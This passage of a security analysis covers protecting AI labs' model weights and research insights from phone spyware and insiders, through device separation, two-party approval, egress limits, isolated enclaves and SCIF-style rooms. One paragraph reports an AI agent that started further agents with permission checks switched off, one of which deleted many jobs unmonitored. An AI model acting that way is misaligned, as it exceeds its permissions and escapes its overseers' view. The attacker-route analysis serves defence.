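The example works only if nothing in chat or email can be used to reach the weights. Such a lab might allow work email on managed personal phones and reasonably accept the risk to its research insights. But the same mailboxes could contain access keys, recovery messages and informal approvals. A lab that chooses the lower security level for insights needs to move these elsewhere first, or its weights will be less secure than their level suggests.

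### From phone to laptop

An implant on a phone cannot read a laptop's disk, but people connect the two for convenience, and some of those connections put work data on the phone.

Shared cloud accounts are the easiest link between phone and laptop to overlook. An Apple or Google account signed in on both devices may sync passwords, notes and photos between them. A work password saved in the laptop's browser can then appear on the phone without anyone attacking the laptop. A shared clipboard can also send a copied access key to the phone. The lab should block personal accounts on work computers and turn off clipboard sharing. At the third security level, RAND also recommends limits on screen capture, on copying to unmanaged devices and on syncing sensitive files to outside cloud storage.

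If someone joins a video call from a phone, an implant on the phone can record whatever the presenter shares on screen. A few lines of code or a diagram may be enough to reveal an insight, so a lab should not let people join from phones when a meeting includes sensitive material on screen.

Cables and radio connections can let an attacker reach the laptop. Charging a phone from a laptop may open a data connection, which a wall charger avoids. A cable with a hidden chip can also carry out an attack, and one costs as little as $180, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. They also cite eight Bluetooth flaws, disclosed in 2017, that affected 5.3 billion devices and could let a nearby attacker take over a device without pairing with it. RAND's catalogue includes attackers who use one compromised wireless device to attack others nearby, and a phone is often within a metre of its owner's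 laptop.

Using a phone as a mobile hotspot also links it to the work laptop. Encryption protects the contents of the laptop's traffic, but an implant on the phone can see which servers the laptop contacts and may be able to attack the laptop over the local connection. A lab can issue separate mobile modems to employees who travel.

A lab should address account and clipboard syncing between phones and work laptops first, because syncing exposes data during normal use, whereas a Bluetooth attack needs a flaw in the laptop's software. It should then disable the ports and radios that staff do not need.

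A dedicated workstation removes most of these links at once for the few people who work directly with the systems around the weights. The lab owns this computer, and employees use it only for that work. It has no personal accounts, email, chat or general web browsing, and it never connects to a phone. Employees read messages on an ordinary laptop and sign in to the sensitive systems from the workstation with a hardware key. The key still relies on the computer it is plugged into, so it is safer to use on a computer that does less.

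Malware on the everyday laptop cannot use sessions open on the workstation. But the separation fails if people email themselves commands or carry files across on a USB drive. The lab has to provide an approved way to move text and code between the two computers, with a check on what arrives, because staff will otherwise find their own.

### Whether a second phone helps

A state that can infect a personal phone without a click can presumably infect a work phone too. The attack reported in The Hacker News' *Pegasus Zero-Click Spyware Exploit Infects Serbian Student Movement Member's iPhone* (2026) used iMessage, which is also built into work iPhones. If so, issuing work phones only gives the attacker a second target.

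The objection is correct if the two phones have the same apps and settings and their owner uses them the same way. An attacker who wants work data can ignore the personal phone and attack the work phone directly, so multiplying the chances of infecting each would understate the risk. The work phone helps only to the extent that it is harder to attack than the personal one.

A lab can make a work phone harder to infect by keeping its number private and switching off iMessage, which Pegasus used against the student. An attacker could still learn the number from a colleague's infected phone, so keeping it private delays an attack more than it prevents one. The lab can also leave out web browsing and any app that shows advertisements. Smalley reports that infected advertisements covertly directed millions of devices to contact the spyware company Candiru, and a phone that never loads an advertisement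 avoids that route.

The lab can also force updates. *Russian state-linked hackers target iPhone, Android devices in zero-click espionage campaign* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes attacks through websites, including a real US trade association's site and a fake site for a London hotel. The French security firm Sekoia attributed the attacks to APT29, a group widely believed to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service. One version used DarkSword against iPhones. All the attacks relied on flaws that Apple and Google had already fixed, so they would not have worked on fully updated phones.

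A phone should count as "fully updated" only if it runs the current operating system, not just the latest patch for an older one. *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026) checked Apple's published fixes for the older iOS 16.7 and could not find a fix for one of the two flaws attackers used against that version. A lab that owns the phones can replace any phone that can no longer run the current system. It can also check them for implants without going through employees' private photos, as it would have to with personal phones.

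Lockdown Mode is also easier to require on a work phone. Apple's *Harden your devices against mercenary spyware with Lockdown Mode* warns that apps, websites and features will not work as usual, but this matters less on a phone with only a few work apps. Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* notes that Apple had not yet seen anyone hack a device in this mode.

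The main evidence against relying on Lockdown Mode is a November 2026 video from the research team Calif, which shows an iPhone 18 Pro being jailbroken (having its system restrictions removed) while the mode was on. AppleInsider's *Apple's Lockdown Mode thwarted by a new persistent iPhone jailbreak* (2026) reports that the jailbreak survived an update to iOS 27.2. As of 8 November, Calif had published no technical details and Apple had not responded. The attack began with a file that the user accepted over AirDrop, Apple's short-range file transfer, so it was neither remote nor zero-click. If the video is genuine, Lockdown Mode can fail once a malicious file is on the phone, but the video does not show that a remote attacker could put one there without the user's help.

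None of these measures stops a zero-day in an app that the work phone has to run, such as the chat app. The lab should therefore assume that an attacker will sometimes read whatever a work phone can open, and limit the phone's access accordingly. Most labs could tolerate the exposure of a calendar and a few days of routine email. Design documents, access keys and the ability to approve requests should stay on computers.

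## Controls between an employee's account and the weights

The first rule for protecting weights is to keep them on servers, not on laptops. A thief who takes a laptop with a copy on it has the model, whatever controls protect the servers. The rule is practical because, as RAND pointed out in 2026, a lab can centralise its weights on secured servers, unlike algorithmic insights, which also exist in documents, conversations and people's memories.

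An attacker then has to reach the servers through the lab's own systems and get the data back out. The lab can put a check at each step, and should design these checks assuming that the attacker controls an employee's phone and may also control the employee's account. A hardware key makes an account hard to take over, but malware on a laptop can still use a session the employee has opened.

### The route from sign-in to export

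| Boundary | What it checks | What an attacker with the employee's account still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | A signature from a registered hardware key | Nothing more |
| Managed device | Whether the lab manages this computer and has approved it | Work through the employee's own laptop |
| Internal network | Where the request comes from and which systems it may contact | Stay within the parts of the network the employee can reach |
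| Research tools | Whether this employee may run this job or query this model | Find a tool that gives out more than it should |
| Weight-holding servers | Whether another person has approved, and whether the software is on the approved list | Get someone else's approval |
| Export | Where the data is going and how much of it there is | Move terabytes through a narrow connection unnoticed |

If no sign-in route accepts a phone, an attacker with only a phone implant cannot sign in. The other boundaries are meant to protect the weights when an attacker gets past sign-in.

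Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten controls that cover most of the route from an employee's account to the weights. One allows only computers that Anthropic manages and has explicitly approved to sign in to systems that contain weights. A lab can enforce such a rule by storing a key in each approved computer's security chip and requiring a signature from that key as well as from the employee's hardware key. If a researcher taps a hardware key against a compromised phone, the attacker gets the hardware key's valid signature but still cannot sign in, because neither the phone nor the attacker's computer has an approved device key.

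Anthropic also restricts employees' devices to a list of approved software. In 2025 Anthropic said only that this list and its detection software block "less sophisticated malware". That modest claim is appropriate because an attacker can exploit a flaw in an approved program, as DarkSword did with the iPhone's browser.

Anthropic separates systems of different sensitivity on its network, so an attacker who takes over a minor system cannot easily reach an important one. It rejects operations on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid. Accounts with special cloud privileges have to sign in again every hour, so an attacker who copies a session token from one has at most an hour to use it, and has to use it from inside the network. Malware on the employee's laptop can meet both conditions, so these rules mainly stop attackers who work from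 their own computers.

Research tools give the lab its best chance to reduce risk without stopping work. Most researchers can do their work without copying the model. A tool on the server can take a question or a training job and return the answer or measurements. An attacker who controls a researcher's account can misuse that tool but gets only what it returns.

An incident at Anthropic shows how querying a model differs from copying its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which lets a program query a model. They had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's analysis of the company's document of that name, adds that they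 did not reach any weights. The lapse was still serious, but Anthropic ended it by closing the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, whereas it could not have taken back a copy of the weights.

According to *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of its safety targets, in February 2026 the company considered a pilot in which all work with its models, including research and training, would go through such interfaces. It chose two other projects instead.

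AI agents complicate this boundary because they can act with an employee's permissions. According to the blogger's analysis, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led it to start more agents with permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted many jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover the agents, so staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake and says its current controls would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks.

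An attacker who controls an employee's account could also instruct an agent. A lab should therefore give each agent narrower permissions than those of the employee who starts it, and log everything the agent does.

### Two-party authorization

Two-party authorization stops an attacker who controls only one account from accessing the weights. At Anthropic, a second person must approve each access request when the employee makes it, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic does not say what device the approver uses. If the approver uses a phone, the last check before the weights depends on that phone being secure.

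The two approvals have to be independent, meaning that whatever gives an attacker one must not also give them the other. They are not independent if the approver reports to the requester and feels unable to refuse, or if one administrator can reset both people's sign-ins. Two phones with the same software are not fully independent either, because a flaw that lets an attacker into one will probably work on the other.

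Even with independent phones, a large pool of approvers weakens the control. Suppose 20 employees can request access to the weights or approve each other's requests. They approve by phone, and each phone has a 5 per cent chance of having an implant. For a named pair, say Ana and Ben, the chance that both phones have implants is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. That sounds safe, but the attacker does not need Ana and Ben. Any two of the 20 will do, and 20 people make 190 pairs. The chance that at least two phones have implants is

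1 − 0.95²⁰ − (20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹) = 1 − 0.358 − 0.377 ≈ 0.26

Here 0.358 is the chance that no phone has an implant, and 0.377 is the chance that exactly one does. The lab's real risk is therefore about 26 per cent, more than 100 times the figure for Ana and Ben.

| People who can approve | Chance that at least two have implants | If the attacker already controls one, chance that at least one other has an implant |
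|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 5 | 2.3% | 19% |
| 10 | 8.6% | 37% |
| 20 | 26% | 62% |
| 50 | 72% | 92% |

A lab should keep the number of people with access to its weights small. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how small. Some insisted that a lab cannot secure its weights without cutting the number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND suggests that better interfaces can ease this conflict, since people who can do their work through a restricted tool do not need access to the weights.

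The system can also choose the approver at random instead of letting the requester choose. If the attacker controls two of the 20 people and makes a request as one of them, the chance that the system picks the other is 1 in 19, or about 5 per cent. But if the attacker makes 20 requests, the chance that at least one is approved rises to about 66 per cent, so somebody has to investigate refused requests.

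All these figures assume that infections are independent. If every approver's phone has the same flaw, a state may be able to infect all of them with little more effort than infecting one. In the extreme case, Ana's and Ben's phones always get infected together, and the chance that both are infected is 5 per cent, the same as for one phone.

Taking phones out of the process helps more than shrinking the pool. Suppose each approver instead uses a separate device that has a 0.1 per cent chance of being compromised. With the same 20 people, the chance that at least two devices are compromised is about 0.02 per cent.

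An ordinary hardware key has no screen, so malware on the approver's laptop could display a request to read test results while the key signs one to copy the weights. A better approval device has its own screen and button and runs no other apps. It displays who is asking, which model they want, what they will do with it, where the data will go and how long the permission lasts. The device signs exactly that text, and the server allows only what it describes.

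The approver still has to read the screen. Someone who approves dozens of routine requests a day will soon stop reading them, which is another reason to send routine work through restricted tools. The approver also has to know that the request came from the employee named on it, and a reply from that employee's phone does not prove it.

A lab can build the two-approval rule into the encryption of the weights. With split knowledge, two people or devices each hold a share of the decryption key, and neither share alone reveals anything about the key. For a toy key of 1011, one share could be the random number 0110, and the other would be 1101, which has a 1 wherever the key and the random share differ. Comparing the two shares in the same way gives back 1011, while someone with only one share still has to consider all 16 possible keys. Split knowledge is stronger than a program that checks for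 two approvals, because an administrator might be able to alter the program. The shares should be combined only inside protected hardware on the server, since a laptop that assembled the key could leak it.

Two-party authorization also has to cover changes to the access rules. Otherwise an attacker who takes over one administrator's account can add an approver, approve a new laptop or raise the egress limit, and then reach the weights without breaking any rules.

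### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are large, a low cap makes them slow to steal. Sending one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 93 days at 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, but about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second.

| Limit | One terabyte | Two terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 185 days |
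| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 19 days |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 44 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 27 minutes |

At 100 megabits per second, copying a terabyte takes about 22 hours, so a thief who starts on a Friday evening can finish before anyone returns to the office. A limit of 1 megabit per second extends this to about three months, giving the lab more time to notice. But the attackers on the phones of Kaspersky's staff went unnoticed for years, so a rate limit protects the weights only if the lab also tracks what goes through the connection.

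The lab can compare the data that leaves with the work that staff have requested. If outbound traffic is limited to 1 megabit per second and legitimate results use 90 per cent of that, a thief has only a tenth of the capacity left. Stealing a terabyte would then take about two and a half years, by which time the model may be out of date.

The limit also has to apply to all exits together. If each of 50 servers can send 1 megabit per second, a thief who uses them all can move a terabyte in 44 hours. An attacker who can run programs beside the weights may also be able to compress them. For example, storing each number in four bits instead of 16 shrinks a two-terabyte copy to half a terabyte, usually with some loss of quality. The lab should therefore base its calculation on the smallest useful copy and control which programs can run beside the weights.

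An attacker with administrator rights could raise a limit on outgoing data if it were enforced only in software. RAND's fourth security level, which is meant to defend against standard operations by leading states, therefore calls for limits enforced in hardware. It also calls for a delay so that someone can review the data before it leaves.

Egress limits rely on the assumption that weights are far larger than legitimate outputs. This assumption is reasonable for a model that only the lab's staff use. If 1,000 employees each received 50 tokens per second without a break, at about four bytes per token, their combined output would be 1.6 megabits per second. It would take about 116 days to reach two terabytes.

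The assumption fails for a popular public service. If customers receive a million tokens per second in total, the answers alone add up to two terabytes in less than six days. Under a limit high enough for that traffic, a thief could send the weights out within a week, but would have to use spare capacity or crowd out customers' answers. The assumption also fails for small models, since a 10-gigabyte model takes only 22 hours to send at 1 megabit per second. And a limit gives almost no protection to algorithmic insights, which may fit in a few lines of code.

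The lab itself also has to move the weights, for example when it installs a model in a new data centre. An egress limit low enough to protect the weights would block that transfer, so it needs a separate route with its own approvals. Anthropic's cloud restrictions address one risk of such a route by stopping anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter.

RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about limits of this kind. Some thought they were incredibly useful and that a lab could adopt them without much harm to legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. The experts may have disagreed partly because they were imagining different systems, since the arithmetic makes such limits much more practical for an internal research model than for a public service.

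A thief could also disguise the weights as ordinary model answers. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in October 2026, describes a prototype that checks whether outputs really come from a particular set of weights. The company built it mainly to detect tampering with its models, but it might also expose stolen data disguised as a model's answer.

### Which insiders Anthropic's controls cover

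When Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025, it listed more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorization, approved-software lists and egress limits that it called preliminary. The egress limits had already forced the company to learn how data leaves its systems, and it expected to tighten them until a thief would find it very difficult to take the weights before someone noticed. The accompanying report listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" as future work, so the controls evidently did not yet cover every route.

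Anthropic aimed these controls mainly at attackers without state backing. It distinguished "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights, from "sophisticated" insiders, who have persistent access or can request temporary access. It put sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders out of scope.

Two-party authorization applies even to the employees whose accounts a thief would most want, so they cannot simply take the weights. But Anthropic did not claim that its protections would hold if one of these employees turned against the company, and an attacker who has fully taken over such an employee's account and laptop can do much the same things as the employee.

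The definition led to a public dispute about who counts as an insider. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025) argued that Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, including any at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run Claude in their data centres. Habryka thought such a team could extract the weights if a senior executive supported it, because it would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines.

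Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies the same protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. Anthropic also replied that a policy update in May had put the scenario out of scope. On that reading, an insider can be anyone with authorized access, regardless of employer. Habryka objected that this could cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers of the policy would expect 50 to 100. Anthropic's representative answered that people outside the company would be a minority of those covered, and doubted that thousands of people at its partners had authorized access.

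Habryka has the better argument about the wording. The policy refers to "internal employees" when it lists the attackers in scope, and few readers would think of a cloud company's executives as Anthropic's insiders. The exchange does not settle whether anyone could steal the weights this way, because Clinton could not discuss specific partnerships.

The dispute matters for phone security because a lab's rules may not apply to its suppliers' staff. If a cloud company's administrator can approve access to a server from a phone, the lab still depends on that phone's security. Anthropic requires its partners to use multi-factor authentication and access approvals, but a code or a tap on a phone can satisfy both requirements. A lab's contracts should specify which devices suppliers' staff may use to meet them.

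The February 2026 risk report defines a sophisticated insider by access to systems that process weights, without mentioning the person's employer. It still keeps such insiders out of scope and says that defending against them needs more investment than Anthropic has made. According to the blogger, the August report lists the same ten controls but redacts caveats on six of them, without identifying which six. The redactions are defensible because the caveats could help an attacker, but outsiders cannot tell whether the caveats describe small exceptions or large ones.

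OpenAI has said that its main code repository does not contain its weights, but that does not establish where they are stored. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, and Vijay Bolina, who formerly held that post at Google DeepMind, are among the credited contributors to a proposed standard for much stronger protection. The document cautions that a credit does not imply endorsement, so their credits are not evidence that either company has adopted the proposals.

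### Weight enclaves in the SL5 draft

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out what a lab would need to build to resist the top-priority operations of the most capable states. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier labs. The group wants labs to be able to reach this level of security by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

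The draft describes two layers of isolation. The lab's most sensitive research happens on a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Inside it are weight enclaves, smaller networks that contain the weights and only the systems that need direct access to them, such as those for training and running the model. An attacker with a researcher's phone, password and everyday laptop could not reach a sign-in page, because neither device can connect to the network.

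Each enclave has a hardware-enforced cap on the data it can send out. Thiergart and colleagues intend the cap to hold even if every other control fails and nobody notices the attack. They assume that weights are substantially larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave, and require other controls where this is false. To keep outputs small, they suggest that the enclave remove a model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer, or combine many results into a summary. If reasoning makes up 90 per cent of a model's output, removing it cuts the traffic to a tenth.

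The draft bars researchers from writing and running code interactively inside an enclave, because an attacker who took over such a session could try one command after another beside the weights and see each result immediately. Researchers instead write code elsewhere, and the lab tests it and signs it cryptographically before it can run in the enclave. This gives the lab a chance to catch a malicious program, but a five-second fix could have to wait for review. The draft allows quicker experiments on the wider isolated network, in confined environments outside the enclaves.

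The draft requires two-party authorization, which it calls dual authorization, for sensitive operations on the weights. At least one of the two people must belong to the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. The lab can enforce the rule by splitting keys or by using software that collects the approvals. Only split keys would still protect the weights if an attacker took control of the approval software.

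An enclave may not span more than one building or site, and enclaves may not connect to each other over a network. A lab that needs to move more data than the cap allows has to carry it on encrypted drives. This could prevent a lab from training one model across several sites, which requires frequent exchanges of large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could exchange data daily by physical delivery, and ask for better ideas.

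The chips are another weakness. According to the draft, memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the server's main processor, and makers of such chips do not promise protection against physical attacks. An attacker might also extract data by combining approved operations that are each harmless alone. Signing each program does not prevent this, and the draft describes only early approaches to the problem.

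This partial standard, now at version 0.1, covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting, and relies on existing government rules for most of the rest. It offers no solution for public services, because nothing on the isolated network may be accessible to the public. It is meant mainly for a lab whose models do AI research internally, which the lab may value more than sales to customers.

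RAND concluded in 2024 that no lab could yet reach its fifth security level. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments, run workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, and begun using some of the necessary controls. It plans to run models for customers or staff in isolated environments "in the near future", but has not said which.

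The change is encouraging because it followed practical work. But Anthropic has not published the productivity results and did not focus on matching physical security in the prototype. Building a test environment also does not show that hundreds of researchers could work in one every day.

### A request for approval at 3 a.m.

Suppose a lab's main model starts giving customers corrupted answers at 3 a.m. The engineer on call suspects damaged weights and requests access to a server that holds them. The request wakes the only other approver, who taps "approve" on their phone and goes back to sleep.

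An attacker with an implant on that phone could produce the same tap without waking anyone. If the attacker also controls the engineer's laptop, the emergency itself may be fake, and the lab's records would look the same as in a real one. The attacker would therefore prefer an emergency exception for phones to other routes, and could use it on any night.

Most urgent repairs do not require access to the weights. An engineer can restart a server, send customers to another site, reinstall the last signed version or turn the service off. The lab can let one person do any of these alone, because none lets that person read or copy the weights. If a copy is damaged, the engineer can investigate it in the morning with a colleague.

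For the few repairs that cannot wait, the lab can give approvers a separate approval device to keep at home during their shifts. The approver's phone may ring to wake them, but the approval has to come from the device. If three approvers are on call and each independently misses one call in ten, all three would miss the same call once in 1,000. The device is easier to steal from a home than from an office, so it should require a PIN and work only during the approver's shift.

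The lab can safely let employees refuse requests or freeze access from their phones. An attacker who compromised a phone could use these controls to prolong an outage, but not to take the weights.

If nobody answers, the service has to stay down. RAND accepts this at its fifth level, where staff may not connect outside devices to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault in a live service. NIST, whose text the SL5 draft builds on, does tell organisations to consider the risks of dual authorization when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. An ordinary outage does not qualify, however much money the lab loses. If a hospital or emergency service relies on the model, the lab should keep an older model ready on separate servers, so that staff never have to open access to the weights in a hurry to restore service.

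## Meeting audio, location and phone-free areas

Hardware keys, approvals and egress limits protect accounts and files, but they do not stop a compromised phone from recording nearby conversations. Even if a researcher's phone cannot open any work system, it could record a meeting about how the lab will train its next model.

### What fits in an hour of speech

Meeting audio would not contain the weights, because nobody reads them aloud. Clear speech compressed by a phone takes about 16 kilobits per second, so an hour takes 16,000 × 3,600 = 57.6 million bits, or about 7 megabytes. One terabyte of weights is as large as about 139,000 hours of speech, or almost 16 years of continuous recording.

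A phone's microphone could in theory pick up data from servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that ultrasound is one of several signals known to carry data out of computers with no network connection. If malware on a server could send 1,000 bits per second this way to a nearby phone, one terabyte would take about 250 years to transfer, but a 256-bit encryption key would take a quarter of a second. A lab should therefore keep phones away from any machine that holds such keys.

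Speech takes up even less space once it is transcribed. At 150 words a minute, an hour of speech is 9,000 words, or about 54 kilobytes of text. A researcher who spends 1,000 hours a year in meetings would generate 7.2 gigabytes of audio but only 54 megabytes of text. An implant could send out the text over a year without noticeably adding to the phone's data use.

People in meetings may say things that could help an attacker reach the weights, such as a door code, the PIN of a shared device or the passphrase of an encrypted drive. An attacker who overhears the PIN for a hardware key could use it once somebody steals the key.

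Recordings, like chat threads, also help an attacker choose whom to target. They reveal who can approve access to the weights, who will be on call next weekend and who resents their manager. Participants in RAND's 2025 workshop on protecting insights consistently rated human intelligence, which includes bribery, seduction and planted job candidates, as the highest-priority threat.

### Algorithmic insights as a target

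Audio is most valuable for stealing algorithmic insights. These include ways to design and train a model, such as a better architecture or a method of cleaning data, and ways to improve a model after its main training or make it cheaper to run.

RAND cites an estimate that such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the requirement halves three times in two years. A rival two years behind that obtained everything a lab had learned in that time could therefore match the lab's performance with about an eighth of the computing power it would otherwise need, though a single insight would usually save far less.

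A thief can run stolen weights at once, but newer models will overtake them, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole the idea before its publication would have gained no working model and would still have needed computers, data and capable engineers, but could have made all their later models more useful.

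Valuable insights can be easy to steal. The attention mechanism, the central idea of the transformer design behind modern language models, is simple enough to explain in conversation. Workshop participants said an insight like it could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

RAND treats visual and audio surveillance as a high-priority threat to insights, because the recording may contain what the attacker wants. Stealing weights is a much more complicated operation, in which surveillance is only a stepping stone. The 2026 report adds six kinds of attack to the earlier catalogue, including surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, and elicitation, in which an attacker steers a friendly conversation towards secrets. The threat ranking relies on the judgement of about 20 experts, since there is no public count of insights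 stolen with microphones.

Audio also limits what an attacker can learn. People cannot convey tens of thousands of lines of training code in a conversation, and in meetings they often point at a screen, which a microphone does not capture. Many insights are useful for only a few weeks before others discover them. A lab needs to identify the few ideas that are both quick to explain and likely to stay valuable, but it does not need to treat every meeting as secret.

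### What location reveals

A phone's location at night usually shows where its owner lives, and therefore where a thief could look for a work laptop or hardware key. RAND's catalogue includes break-ins at employees' homes, devices taken from hotel rooms and "security inspections" at airports, all of which are easier to plan with a target's travel history.

Location data also reveals meetings. If the phones of a researcher and a chip supplier's engineer are in the same building on three afternoons, an attacker learns about a project that neither company has announced. Repeated visits by several infrastructure staff to an unmarked warehouse may reveal a data centre.

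In November 2017 the fitness app Strava published a world map of its users' exercise routes, without names. Two months later Nathan Ruser, a student in Australia, pointed out that the map traced the outlines of military bases in places such as Syria and Afghanistan, where hardly anyone else used the app. Nobody had hacked a device. In August 2018 the Pentagon banned deployed personnel from using location features in operational areas. An implant on a phone gives an attacker more information than the map did, because the attacker knows whose phone it is.

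If the same 40 phones stop moving at one door every morning, an attacker can infer where the phone-free area is and who works in it. A lab can make this harder by putting phone lockers at the main entrance and having everyone in the building use them. If the site is unmarked, staff would have to leave their phones at a different location.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that the company found the device on or around 30 September. According to Lacsina's *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*, OpenAI says it told the FBI and dismissed the engineer.

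The engineer was arrested on 9 October, and a judge then ordered him held without bail as a flight risk (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). He was released in late November, according to *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026), which quoted his lawyer as looking forward to defending the case.

*OpenAI's Kazoo-Grade Spying Incident* (Uren, 2026) reports prosecutors' allegations that the engineer wrapped a small circuit board in toilet paper and plugged it into a television's USB port. The board has a microphone, a camera and Wi-Fi, and sells for $13.90. Prosecutors also allege that in the preceding days the engineer used a spouse's ChatGPT account to research how to build a continuous recorder. It is for a court to decide who put the device there and for whom.

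*Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room* (Compton and Casiano, 2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, the room hosted confidential discussions of research, product plans and business opportunities. Prosecutors arguing against bail cited the defendant's frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family. That contact does not establish that a government ordered the recording.

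The engineer has since been accused of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential ones, according to *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026). That headline presents the recording as fact, but it is still an allegation. *Saudi OpenAI Employee Arrested After Hidden Recording Device Allegedly Found* (Pandey, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had no indication of customer data theft. That statement covers only customer data, while the room was used for talks about research and strategy.

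TechSpot quotes a description of the device as "sophisticated", while Uren calls the alleged attempt "almost comically amateur". OpenAI thought someone might have modified the board to encrypt its data to hinder investigators, which would take some skill. But the hardware was cheap, and the difficult part was getting into the room, which an employee with a badge could do without a state's resources.

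A phone ban alone would not have stopped the device, because it was not a phone. People who had left their phones outside might even have spoken more freely in front of it. The television's USB port could also power the device continuously, which gave it an advantage over a phone.

A lab has to search the room to find such a device. It can also remove equipment with spare ports, or block the ports. A scan for unknown radios may find a recorder that uses Wi-Fi, but not one that stores everything on a memory card with its radio off. Somebody has to collect that recorder, so searching people as they leave gives the lab another chance to find it.

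Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) concluded from the case that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can see. Such controls would address the alleged copying of files better than any rule about meeting rooms. If the engineer used a phone to take the alleged photographs, a phone-free work floor might also have prevented them.

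Outsiders can bug a room without help from a disloyal employee. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal containing a listening device, which American officials did not find until 1952. The device had no battery and worked only when someone outside aimed a radio signal at it. In 2004 Australian intelligence officers posed as aid workers renovating government offices in East Timor and bugged the cabinet room. A lab that searches its staff but lets a decorator work alone in its boardroom could be bugged the same way.

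### How a SCIF works

US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence in SCIFs, or sensitive compartmented information facilities. Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) sets the policy, and a companion standard and technical specifications cover construction and operation. Thiergart and colleagues summarise the building requirements in their SL5 draft. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, who want AI labs to borrow the idea, describe what happens at the door. The main steps are:

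1. The agency puts other barriers around the facility, such as fences and guarded entrances, so that an intruder is likely to be noticed before reaching it.
2. Builders make the walls, floor and ceiling into one continuous barrier. Ducts, pipes and cables must not leave gaps in it.
3. They insulate it against sound. At the level called Sound Group 3, someone outside may faintly hear loud speech but cannot understand it. At Sound Group 4, even very loud sounds are faint or inaudible.
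4. They fit alarms to every entrance and motion sensors inside. Guards must respond within 15 minutes if staff lock the material in approved containers when they leave, and within five minutes if they do not.
5. Staff and visitors leave phones and other personal electronics in lockers outside. An official has to approve any portable device that goes in.
6. Guards may search people and bags on the way in and out, and inspectors regularly check for devices left inside.
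7. Specialists decide what protection the facility needs against signals that escape from its equipment, a problem known by the code name TEMPEST. They may call for radio shielding in the walls or filters on the power lines.
8. A government official accredits the facility before anyone uses it.

Sound insulation is warranted because attackers can eavesdrop from outside. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a handheld directional microphone with an effective range of 150 metres, and a 2014 experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which researchers recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of a bag of crisps vibrating with the sound. Windows can therefore expose speech as well as whiteboards, and Thiergart and colleagues would forbid them except where a safety code requires them.

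A phone in a locker beside the meeting room's thin door can still record the meeting, so lockers should be some distance away or behind sound insulation.

Officials can make exceptions for medical devices after considering whether each one can record, store or transmit anything. A simple hearing aid without a radio raises few concerns, while a glucose sensor that sends readings to its wearer's phone raises more. A lab also needs to let an ambulance crew in without searching their equipment. Meanwhile, staff can cover screens and stop talking, and the security team can inspect the room afterwards.

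Volkov and colleagues suggest that labs use such rooms to let outside auditors work directly with a model's weights. The auditors could do whatever they liked inside but could not take out paper or flash drives. This would protect weights much better than insights, because an auditor can remember an idea but not a terabyte of data.

### Breaches inside secure facilities

People do bring recorders into phone-free areas, even in government. In December 2017 Omarosa Manigault Newman, then a White House aide, recorded John Kelly, the chief of staff, firing her in the Situation Room, a secure facility. She released the recording in August 2018.

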